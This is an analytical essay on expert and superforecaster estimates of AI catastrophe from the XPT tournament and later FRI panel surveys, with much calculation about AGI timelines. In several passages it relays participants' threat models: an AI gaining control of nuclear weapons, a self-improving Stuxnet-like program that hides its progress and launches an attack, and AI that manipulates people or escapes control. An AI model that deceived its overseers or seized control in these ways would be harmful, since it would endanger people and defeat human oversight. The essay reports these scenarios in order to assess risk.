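A hostile AI would need control of something dangerous to cause a catastrophe. Many participants with low forecasts expected people to recognize the risk and refuse to give AI sole control of nuclear weapons. One argued that a machine's faster decisions would bring no advantage in a nuclear war, because missiles take time to arrive, and that a machine could start a war by misreading its sensors. Another team replied that armed forces were already looking for quicker ways to respond to a suspected attack, and might adopt AI in the false belief that it would be less likely than people to launch in error. A third team thought people would hand responsibility for vital systems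 to AI because it was efficient and convenient.

The argument that governments will keep people in charge of launch decisions supports a low risk estimate for 2030 much better than a low one for 2100. Forecasters had to expect this to last only eight more years for the 2030 estimate but 78 for the 2100 one, even as AI became more capable and rival states came under pressure to use it.

Regulation, by contrast, would do little for the first years of danger if governments act only once the danger is visible, because the first dangerous systems would arrive before the rules. It would mainly make later decades safer. One team's optimists expected governments to develop rules if and when AI became dangerous, while its pessimists did not think regulation was possible. A participant elsewhere imagined a law that forbade anyone to train an AI to manipulate people for a goal. Regulation that follows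 the danger can support a very low figure for 2030 only if no dangerous system exists by then, and in that case the figure is low because dangerous AI is expected later.

Some forecasters also doubted that people would react even then. One team thought the threat might seem too strange to take seriously, and that people who have to worry about cancer and car accidents have little attention left for a danger they share with everyone else. It also mentioned the pull of short-term profit on companies and nations.

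Teams also disagreed about safety research. One thought the field would keep growing and that forecasters tend to underestimate defensive measures. Another replied that safety research was falling behind. It cited a tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind, where forecasters underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one with some connection to safety. The team called this an isolated example. If safety work needs time to catch up, slower AI progress lowers the risk at every date, and a sudden advance in the 2020s would be especially dangerous.

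### AI catastrophe without AGI

The argument that a catastrophe can't happen before AGI fails if less capable AI could cause one. One team described two ways narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, might do so. People could use it where catastrophe is already possible, as in war or in work with nuclear material and pathogens. They could also come to depend on it in essential systems such as energy, food supply, finance and the internet.

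Another team focused on militaries. It argued that they tend to adopt new technology, overestimate their own abilities, and often misunderstand both their own new tools and those of other countries. The team expected the chance of AI leading to a nuclear war to rise as AI spread into strategic planning. An AI system could cause such a war without having any goals of its own, by giving leaders a false picture of an enemy attack.

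The most elaborate scenario in the summaries is less convincing. One team imagined a military program to build a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The new virus learns to improve itself and hides its progress. Its makers test whether it can take over industrial control systems and launch nuclear weapons against a hostile country, and it passes. It then decides to prove itself in a real attack and chooses 1 May, when military parades provide cover. The scenario depends on a program that wants to prove itself and on nuclear weapons that can be launched through industrial control software. The story's more ordinary failure, a careless military project that loses track of what its software can do, is easier to believe.

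The superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.50%, fifty times their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe. If AI played a decisive part in just one in fifty of those nuclear catastrophes, that alone would account for their whole AI figure. If it played such a part in one in ten, the risk would be 0.05%, five times their AI figure. So they must have thought AI was very unlikely to trigger a nuclear war before 2031, or else they didn't count such a war as an AI catastrophe. The AI experts' forecast of 0.35% leaves more room for this risk, but a risk of 0.05% would explain only a seventh of it.

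Many participants would probably have counted such a war, since they interpreted "cause" broadly, but people could reasonably disagree. If a president orders a launch after an AI system gives a false warning, one forecaster may blame the AI and another the president. In a later survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which seems to leave less room for indirect causes.

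Much less can be said about the biological route in the early years. Many forecasters on one team mentioned an AI releasing an extremely dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose. FRI asked about catastrophe from engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters in that survey put the chance by 2100 at 0.8%. Even if AI caused every engineered pandemic of that size, this route would account for less than two-fifths of their 2.13% for AI catastrophe by the same date. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts rated biological risk the least likely of the man-made dangers in the XPT to cause a catastrophe.

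Narrow AI is a good reason to put the early risk above the superforecasters' 0.01%, because the weapons and armed forces that might misuse AI already existed in 2022. It is also a reason to expect the risk to keep rising as more weapons and armed forces come to rely on AI. The counterarguments about keeping people in control also apply here, but they are weaker because a person who makes the final decision may still depend on a machine for the facts.

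### Sudden self-improvement and careless developers

Participants with high forecasts often argued that AI might suddenly become much more capable. Once a system could do AI research, it could make itself better at it, and each improvement would help it find the next. One team thought the resulting system might outwit people, manipulate them or break into the software they depend on. Another feared that the process would run too fast for anyone to understand, let alone control.

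One participant on the extinction question roughly estimated that such a loop might start after computing power grew by another five to fifteen orders of magnitude (five is a factor of 100,000), or after an equivalent improvement in algorithms. If computing power for the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years from 2022, the loop would begin between 2032 and 2052. Better algorithms would bring it forward, possibly into the 2020s. But on that estimate most of the danger lies in the 2030s and 2040s, when the XPT medians also imply the highest yearly risk of AI catastrophe.

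AI might also surprise people without improving itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. One team took this as a sign that larger models would keep gaining abilities their makers hadn't planned. Another team wrote that companies and society might not be ready if making a model four times larger unexpectedly produced AGI.

AI might improve suddenly, so the absence of dangerous AI in 2022 was weak evidence about 2029, which is a reason not to put the early risk extremely low. More importantly, a sudden jump in any decade would make the arguments for low risk much weaker. They rely on governments regulating AI once the danger is visible, armies resisting while an AI is still gathering resources, and safety researchers learning from early failures, all of which depend on gradual progress. The best reply is again that growth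 may level off, or that an improving system may hit an obstacle that more intelligence doesn't remove, such as the time needed to build factories.

The team that described self-improvement added that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether this makes the early years dangerous depends on how many developers could build such a system. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5%. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. In 2022, few organisations could afford to train the most advanced models. That number will probably grow as computing becomes cheaper, so carelessness is mainly a reason to expect the risk to increase with time.

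### What divided the two groups

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the debates about AI centred on how fast AI would progress, whether people could make it follow human values, and whether they would choose to use dangerous systems. The more worried participants were more pessimistic on all three questions. Karger was grouping people by their level of concern, though, and the split between superforecasters and AI experts was somewhat different.

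Both groups expected impressive progress. For example, FRI asked when an AI would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers, and the AI experts answered 2038 and the superforecasters 2050. The groups differed much more on whether the world economy would grow by over 15% in any year this century, which the AI experts gave a 25% chance and the superforecasters less than 3%. Karger's explanation was that people may agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how quickly the world will adopt it, and under how much regulation. Slow adoption would keep AI out of critical systems for longer, which would reduce the early risk from narrow AI as well as the later risk from AGI.

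He also mentioned that participants who thought one danger more likely tended to think the others more likely too, which might reflect a general belief that the world is fragile. Such a belief can't fully explain why the experts gave higher numbers than the superforecasters, because both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100. It also can't explain the groups' disagreement over how soon AI could do serious harm, because it would raise the risk from AI at every date.

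These arguments may have had little influence on some of the forecasts. The documents that FRI gave participants included earlier estimates of AI risk. One participant, quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, put AI extinction at 22% and suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the most alarming views a reasonable person could hold. The published AI estimates that Hadshar compares with the XPT's are all for 2070 or later. Participants who relied on such estimates had guidance for the late century but nothing comparable for 2030, which may partly explain why the two groups' early figures differ by such a large factor. Others seem to have given the dates little thought. One participant recalled teammates who considered some events more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another recalled a man who said that humanity could not die out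 unless God decided to end the world.

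## How the expected arrival of advanced AI shapes the forecasts

Many XPT participants thought an AI catastrophe could not happen before AGI, so their forecasts of catastrophe depended partly on when they expected AGI. FRI asked about that too, and the answers suggest that the superforecasters' figure for 2030 is so low mainly because they thought AGI would almost certainly not exist by then. Both groups expected AGI to arrive by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about how dangerous it would be.

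### Catastrophe with and without AGI

A forecast of catastrophe by some date can be split into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe, given no AGI)

The probability of catastrophe by a given date is the sum of two parts, one for futures in which AGI has arrived by then and one for futures in which it has not. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AGI arrives by then and 0.5% if it doesn't. The first part is 20% × 5%, or 1%, and the second is 80% × 0.5%, or 0.4%, so her forecast is 1.4%.

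The second part is the risk of disasters that don't require AGI, such as a nuclear war started by a false warning from a military AI system. It matters most at early dates, when AGI is unlikely. For someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030, a one-in-10,000 risk without AGI adds about as much to the total as a one-in-100 risk if it arrives.

The XPT asked forecasters for the total risk and the chance of AGI, but not for the risk with and without AGI. Dividing the total risk by the chance of AGI gives an upper limit on the risk given AGI. The risk given AGI equals that limit only if no catastrophe could happen without AGI.

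### When the participants expected AGI

FRI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Using his judgement avoided a technical test that might look foolish decades later. The table compares the answers, as given in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), with the catastrophe and extinction forecasts.

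| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Catastrophe divided by AGI | Superforecasters | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Catastrophe divided by AGI | AI experts | 3.9% | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| Extinction divided by AGI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.51% |
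| Extinction divided by AGI | AI experts | 0.22% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, because FRI gave it only to a random selection of participants. Their median is therefore one person's answer, and the ratios divide a forecast from some thirty people by one from five. The spread of the five experts' answers tripled during the tournament despite discussion, while the spread of the superforecasters' answers fell by about 42%. The medians for all experts, a group of 12 to 15 people that included specialists in other fields, were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. On that evidence, the 9% for 2030 is the least reliable of the AI experts' figures.

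In a second question, FRI asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. For nine AI experts, it was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. This standard was easier to meet than Bostrom's approval. On a straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100, the chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI reaches 50% only in about 2077.

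### How much of the curve is timing

The ratio is constant over only part of the period. It would be the same at every date if AGI were equally dangerous whenever it came and nothing else mattered.

The superforecasters' chance of catastrophe rises 73-fold between 2030 and 2050. Over the same period, their chance of AGI rises 20.5-fold, and the ratio of the chance of catastrophe to the chance of AGI rises 3.6-fold. Multiplying these two increases gives the 73-fold rise, so most of it comes from the expected timing of AGI. Between 2050 and 2100, their chance of AGI rises a further 3.6-fold but the ratio falls by a fifth, so timing accounts for the whole increase. The AI experts' chance of catastrophe rises 14-fold between 2030 and 2050, because their chance of AGI rises fivefold and the ratio rises 2.8-fold. Between 2050 and 2100 it rises 2.4-fold. The ratio rises by a quarter over that period,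 and the rest of the increase comes from the higher chance of AGI.

The ratios for 2030 are low because AGI that arrives by the end of that year will have had little time to do harm by then. If it were equally likely to arrive at any point between the close of the tournament and the end of 2030, it would have existed for four years on average. If arrival is also spread evenly within each later period, the average time since arrival grows to 11 years by 2050 and 35 by 2100 in the superforecasters' forecasts, and to 13 and 45 in the AI experts' forecasts.

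These averages also suggest that both groups expected the danger to be concentrated in the first decade or two after AGI arrives. If AGI brought the same danger every year, the ratio would grow roughly in proportion to the time since arrival. In both groups it roughly does so up to 2050. Between 2050 and 2100 that time more than triples, but the superforecasters' ratio for catastrophe falls and the AI experts' rises by only a quarter.

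For extinction, the AI experts' ratio grows by less than half after 2050, which fits a danger that comes soon after AGI arrives, but the superforecasters' ratio grows 3.5-fold, about as fast as the time since arrival. The superforecasters may have thought that AGI could kill a tenth of humanity fairly soon or not at all, but would need many decades to reach the last remote populations. Some of the steep rise may also come from the difficulty of choosing between tiny probabilities, as it may in their forecasts of extinction from nuclear war.

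### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

FRI came closer to asking about the risk given AGI in a survey it ran between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament had closed. Participants answered alone, with no prizes for accuracy. Most of the survey period followed the release of ChatGPT. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts |
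|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI (XPT) | 0.225% | 2% (21) |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23) |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23) |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23) |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23) |

AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI meant that world GDP in some year exceeded 115% of its previous peak. The figures in the first row are lower than the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% because they cover only people who also answered the survey. Leaving out about ten superforecasters cut their median by two-fifths.

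The superforecasters' figure is 4.4 times as high when they assume AGI by 2070, and the AI experts' is three times as high. The question's wording also changed between the first row and the others, so these ratios don't directly measure how much AGI matters. In the survey, FRI asked participants to assume AGI had arisen by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction, without naming AI as the cause or repeating the tournament's population threshold. The answers therefore also cover extinction from asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases.

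This matters most for the superforecasters. In the tournament, their median forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as their later figure for a world with AGI. Since they thought AI was the largest single source of extinction risk, they are unlikely to have meant that AGI's arrival would leave the total risk unchanged. More likely, many of them read the survey question as one about AI, and some may also have rounded their answers. The fourfold increase is therefore an uncertain measure of how much risk AGI would add.

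The AI experts' 6% is further from any background risk, so it probably better reflects their views about AI. But they gave a lower figure of 3% if transformative AI arrived by 2070, even though they thought it less likely than AGI (15% against 20%). They may have seen a year of enormous economic growth as a sign that people were still in charge and benefiting from AI. With 23 respondents, the difference could equally be due to chance.

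The forecasts for 2200 show the same difference between the groups. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk triples between 2100 and 2200, whereas the AI experts' rises by only a sixth, which puts six-sevenths of their risk before 2100. If AGI arrived in 2055, it would have existed for 45 years by 2100 and 145 by 2200, about three times as long, so the superforecasters' answers are consistent with a constant annual risk from AGI. Some of their increase may be ordinary background risk, since a constant annual risk from all causes that added up to 1% by 2100 would reach about 2.3% by 2200. By these figures, the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters about the first decades with AGI and slightly less worried about the century after.

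### The ratio depends on the AGI forecast

In the same survey, FRI asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2070. The superforecasters answered 13% and the AI experts 20%. Yet the superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A straight line through each group's other answers reaches about 42% in 2070 for the superforecasters and about 62% for the AI experts.

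Definitions explain part of the difference, because a philosopher might recognise AGI long before cheap AI could do everyone's job, but they can't explain all of it. Hadshar notes that about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only about 26% had given it at least an even chance by 2070. Among all experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. The AI experts' answers on economic growth are stranger still. They gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a 5% chance that world GDP would ever exceed 115% of its previous peak by 2100. These are the same event, so the later date should have the higher figure.

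How dangerous the forecasts imply AGI would be depends heavily on which AGI forecast is used. If the catastrophe forecasts rise in a straight line from 2050 to 2100, they reach about 1.3% for the superforecasters and 7.8% for the AI experts by 2070. If all of that risk comes from AGI, dividing by the chance of AGI gives the chance of catastrophe should AGI arrive. The result is 3% and 13% using the chance that Bostrom affirms AGI, and 10% and 39% using the survey's chance of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely but keeps the same catastrophe forecast must believe either that AGI would be very dangerous or that much of the danger comes without it.

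FRI also fed the XPT forecasts into two models of when AI will become transformative. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates when the computing power to train such a system will be affordable, using the brain and evolution as guides to how much is needed. With the superforecasters' forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic progress, the model gives a chance of transformative AI of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. The ratios become 0.3%, 3.7% and 3.5%, again rising until 2050 and then staying almost level.

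The other model, from the research organisation Epoch, gives an earlier date. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' inputs imply a 38% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 66% by 2100, and the experts' inputs imply 49% and 74%. The superforecasters' ratio is then 1.9% for 2050 and 3.2% for 2100, so it rises after mid-century instead of falling. Both models use only some of the participants' views, and the superforecasters directly gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070. It is therefore reasonable to read the numbers as level after 2050, but a change in the arrival dates is enough to make them rise or fall.

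### What earlier AGI would do to the forecasts

If the superforecasters kept their view of how dangerous AGI would be by each date but adopted the AI experts' view of when it would arrive, their risk of catastrophe would be 0.09% by 2030 (9% × 1%) and 1.6% by 2050 (46% × 3.6%). This first calculation assumes that every catastrophe requires AGI, so that the ratios above are the risk given AGI.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
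|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same, with the AI experts' AGI dates | 0.09% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts' forecast | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The 2030 figure becomes nine times as high, the 2050 figure a little more than doubles, and the 2100 figure rises by about a sixth. Expecting AGI sooner can multiply a small chance of its arrival many times over, but a chance that is already 75% can rise by a third at most.

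The effect on the 2030 forecast is weaker if some of the risk doesn't depend on AGI. If half of the superforecasters' 0.01% comes from futures without AGI, the risk is 0.5% with AGI and about 0.005% without it. With a 9% chance of AGI, the total is 9% × 0.5% plus 91% × 0.005%, or 0.05%. That is five times the original forecast instead of nine.

The same arithmetic splits the disagreement between the groups into two factors: the chance of AGI, and the ratio of catastrophe risk to that chance. The AI experts' forecast for 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', because their chance of AGI is 9 times as high and their ratio is 3.9 times as high. The factors are 2.2 and 3.1 for 2050, and 1.2 and 4.8 for 2100. The groups therefore disagreed largely about whether AGI would exist by 2030, but their disagreement about 2100 was almost wholly over what it would do.

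Forecasters outside the XPT expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, gave a 31% chance that an AI able to pass a demanding Turing test would exist by 2030, according to Hadshar. If AGI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, as the superforecasters estimated, that would mean a 0.31% chance of catastrophe by 2030, close to the AI experts' 0.35%. Someone could therefore reach about the same figure as the AI experts for 2030 without thinking AGI any more dangerous than the superforecasters did. But passing the Turing test is a lower standard than replacing human labour, so applying the 1% estimate to it probably overstates the risk.

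The risk given AGI might also change if AGI came early. Less time for regulation and safety research would raise it, while a shortage of automated factories and laboratories would lower it. The shortage matters less over several decades, since people can automate factories after AGI arrives, but there might not be time for that by the end of 2030. Moving AGI earlier could therefore raise the 2050 figure by more than the table shows. For 2030, it is unclear whether the table overstates or understates the effect.

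### AGI dates in 2026

Evidence since the tournament favours earlier dates than the superforecasters gave in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute checked four AI benchmarks and found that superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts had given them 24.6%. One of these results was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Solving contest problems is far from doing every job, so this is modest evidence about AGI, but it counts more against the superforecasters, who expected slower progress. The Bostrom question will resolve in 2030.

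*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer dates from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran of its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

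The experts, who include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, gave a median probability of 80% that advanced AI would arrive. If it did, they put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2039 at 25%, by the end of 2050 at 50% and by the end of 2065 at 75%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median arrival year of 2047.

The years apply only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To compare them with the XPT forecasts, the probabilities have to be multiplied by the 80% chance of that happening. This gives the experts roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters reach 40% by 2047. Superforecasters in the 2022 XPT gave 20.5% by 2050, so the superforecasters' estimate for mid-century has about doubled, even though the newer definition of AGI looks harder to meet. The experts' 40% is slightly below the 46% from the five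 AI experts in 2022, but the people and the definition are both different.

If the XPT superforecasters kept their 3.6% risk given AGI, a chance of just over 40% that AGI arrives by 2050 would raise their forecast of catastrophe by that date from 0.73% to about 1.5%. Their forecast for 2100 would barely change, since an 80% chance of AGI by then is close to their earlier 74.8%. The new dates are of little help for 2030. They imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the experts' chance for 2030 must be lower, but the published quartiles are consistent with both 1% and 9%, and the difference between those two numbers accounted for most of the 35-fold gap.

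The two groups on the 2026 panel expect AGI by mid-century and at almost the same time, with the superforecasters expecting it slightly sooner. If they still disagree about catastrophe by 2050, it must be because they expect AI to do different things, with or without AGI.

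## Surveys and panels since the tournament

In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel that had just forecast when AGI would arrive how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. The chances they gave for a catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are close to those of the XPT's superforecasters if AI improves slowly, and to those of the XPT's AI experts if it improves rapidly. In both cases, the yearly risk they gave up to the end of 2030 is several times higher than what the matching XPT group gave in 2022. Other surveys since the tournament have found near-term chances of 10% or 20%, mainly because they count much smaller disasters.

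### The 2026 panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) will run for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts are a broader group than the thirty in the XPT. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts were 97 research staff at policy institutes, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people who worked in industry.

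The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI asked respondents for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. FRI also asked them to imagine different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

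The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. FRI's summary of the survey wave doesn't include any measure of how much the experts disagreed. It also gives medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still see much less danger.

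Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to alarm governments into imposing protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

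The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is harder to explain for 2100 than for 2030. AGI could still arrive after slow progress until 2030, and the experts' median year for it, if it comes this century, was 2050. If a slow start only delayed the danger by twenty years, the risk by 2100 should be nearly as high as in the rapid scenario, but it is 2% rather than 10%. If a slow start still left a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, the risk given AGI would be at most 2.7% (2% divided by 75%), about a quarter of the 10% in the rapid scenario. So the experts either think AGI is much safer when it comes later, or take a slow 2020s as a sign that it may not come this century.

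The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. FRI also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. This avoids the errors that come from combining medians for different questions. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Respondents who attributed more of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Those who attributed less thought the other dangers were substantial without it.

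These shares suggest that the experts didn't expect rapid AI progress to change the risk from other causes very much. In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves 5 for other causes. In the slow scenario, AI's 2% risk is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and other causes again account for about 5 points. This is only a rough check because it combines medians. But if the experts had expected AI to prevent many wars or pandemics, the risk from other causes should have been noticeably lower in the rapid scenario.

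### The 2022 and 2026 figures together

The table compares the panel's forecasts with the medians that Hadshar reports for the XPT. The yearly risks are calculated as before, with the first period starting at the close of each survey.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly to 2030 | Yearly 2031–2050 | Yearly 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
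| AI catastrophe, panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI catastrophe, panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Any cause, XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Any cause, panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | – | – | 15% | – | – | – |

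The long-range figures in the slow scenario nearly match the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, and those in the rapid scenario nearly match the AI experts'. This may be partly a coincidence, because people often answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement in 2022 could have been about which scenario to expect. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, so the superforecasters were mostly imagining something like the slow scenario.

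The way the risk is spread over time has changed more than its total. Both XPT groups had a much lower yearly risk before 2031 than in the two decades after. In the rapid scenario, the panel's yearly risk is as high before 2031 as in those two decades, and it halves after 2050. In the slow scenario, the yearly risk still rises after 2030, but by a factor of less than three instead of thirty. The rapid scenario assumes that extremely capable AI exists by 2030, so one would expect the danger to start early. The smaller rise in the slow scenario is more interesting, because the panel was told to imagine that AI was still an assistant.

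### Less time until 2030

Forecasts "by 2030" covered 8 years and 2 months when the XPT closed on 31 October 2022, but a little over four and a half years when the panel's survey closed on 10 June 2026. The same cumulative probability therefore implies a higher yearly risk in the panel's survey than in the XPT.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 0.35% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 in her 2022 forecast and gives the same figure in 2026. Her yearly risk has risen 1.8-fold, from 0.043% to 0.077%, because the same total is now spread over fewer years. If she had kept the yearly risk the same, her forecast would have fallen to 0.20%.

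A forecaster whose figure stays the same as the deadline approaches hasn't necessarily changed her mind, though. Suppose she thought in 2022 that AI would be nearly harmless until about 2028 and dangerous after that. She might have put 0.01 percentage points of risk before June 2026 and 0.34 after it. In 2026 she would then answer 0.34% without having changed her view. Anyone who expects the danger to begin with AGI should distribute the risk in roughly this way, so the near-doubling in average yearly risk reflects a change of opinion only for people who had spread the risk evenly.

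As a date gets closer, an unchanged forecast implies a higher yearly risk, and the increase is largest for the nearest date. Between 2022 and 2026, the time left until the end of 2050 shrank from 28 years to less than 25, so the same forecast now implies a yearly risk 15% higher. For 2100, the increase is only 5%. Forecasts for 2100 made in 2022 and 2026 can therefore be compared almost directly, but forecasts for 2030 can't.

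The adjustment widens the differences in the table. In the slow scenario, the panel's 0.08% is eight times the superforecasters' 0.01%, but its yearly risk is fourteen times theirs. In the rapid scenario, the panel's 1% is about three times the AI experts' 0.35%, but its yearly risk is five times theirs.

### Who answered, and what FRI asked them to assume

The XPT's participants didn't have to assume any particular speed of progress, so comparing their forecasts with the panel's requires weighting the panel's scenarios by how likely they are. Leaving aside intermediate speeds, a 25% chance of rapid progress and the experts' medians give a risk of about 0.31% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. These figures lie between those of the two XPT groups at every date, but the 2030 figure almost equals the AI experts' 0.35%, while the 2100 figure is a third of theirs. The rapid scenario accounts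 for four-fifths of the risk by 2030. Lowering its probability to 5% reduces the 2030 figure to 0.13%, so that figure depends mainly on the probability given to AI outdoing the best humans within five years.

Other differences probably make the panel's figures lower than an exact repeat of the XPT would have produced. The panel's question covered only catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which leaves out some disasters that XPT participants might have counted. The panel's experts also include many economists and policy researchers, whereas many XPT experts had worked on existential risk. Given these differences, the panel's early figures are surprisingly high. But ChatGPT and later AI systems came out between the two surveys, and nobody can separate their effect from the effects of wording and recruitment without asking the same people the same question.

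### A scenario question that FRI corrected

In the first wave of its panel, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that FRI had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. These answers do not supply the missing weights, although FRI reported them as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios.

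The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 would answer 20%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another forecaster might see a 20% chance that AI will advance so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and an 80% chance that nobody does. He would also answer 20%, although he expects a very different future. An average of such answers shows how the panel expects its own opinions to divide, which is related to the probability of each future but isn't a substitute for it.

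Another, smaller objection was that choosing "rapid" means only that the rapid description fits better than the other two, not that everything in it has come true. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) left out this qualification at first. It changed the wording in both the report and its forum post after readers complained, according to the comments under the post. One critic, who writes as titotal, had discussed the problem with FRI and published an analysis of it.

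The 2025 critic also thought that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left respondents who expected little progress with no scenario to choose. The Forecasting Research Institute now summarises its slow scenario as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant. Whether that counts as slow depends on how much progress someone expects. If the description in the 2026 survey was as ambitious as the critic thought, the 0.08% applies to a world with quite advanced AI, and a forecaster who expects less than that would probably give a lower figure.

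### Smaller disasters

In the same wave, FRI asked how likely it was that, before the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been far less worried than AI experts about a catastrophe that kills some 800 million people, but they were slightly more pessimistic than the panel's experts about this much smaller event.

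The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these could happen without AGI.

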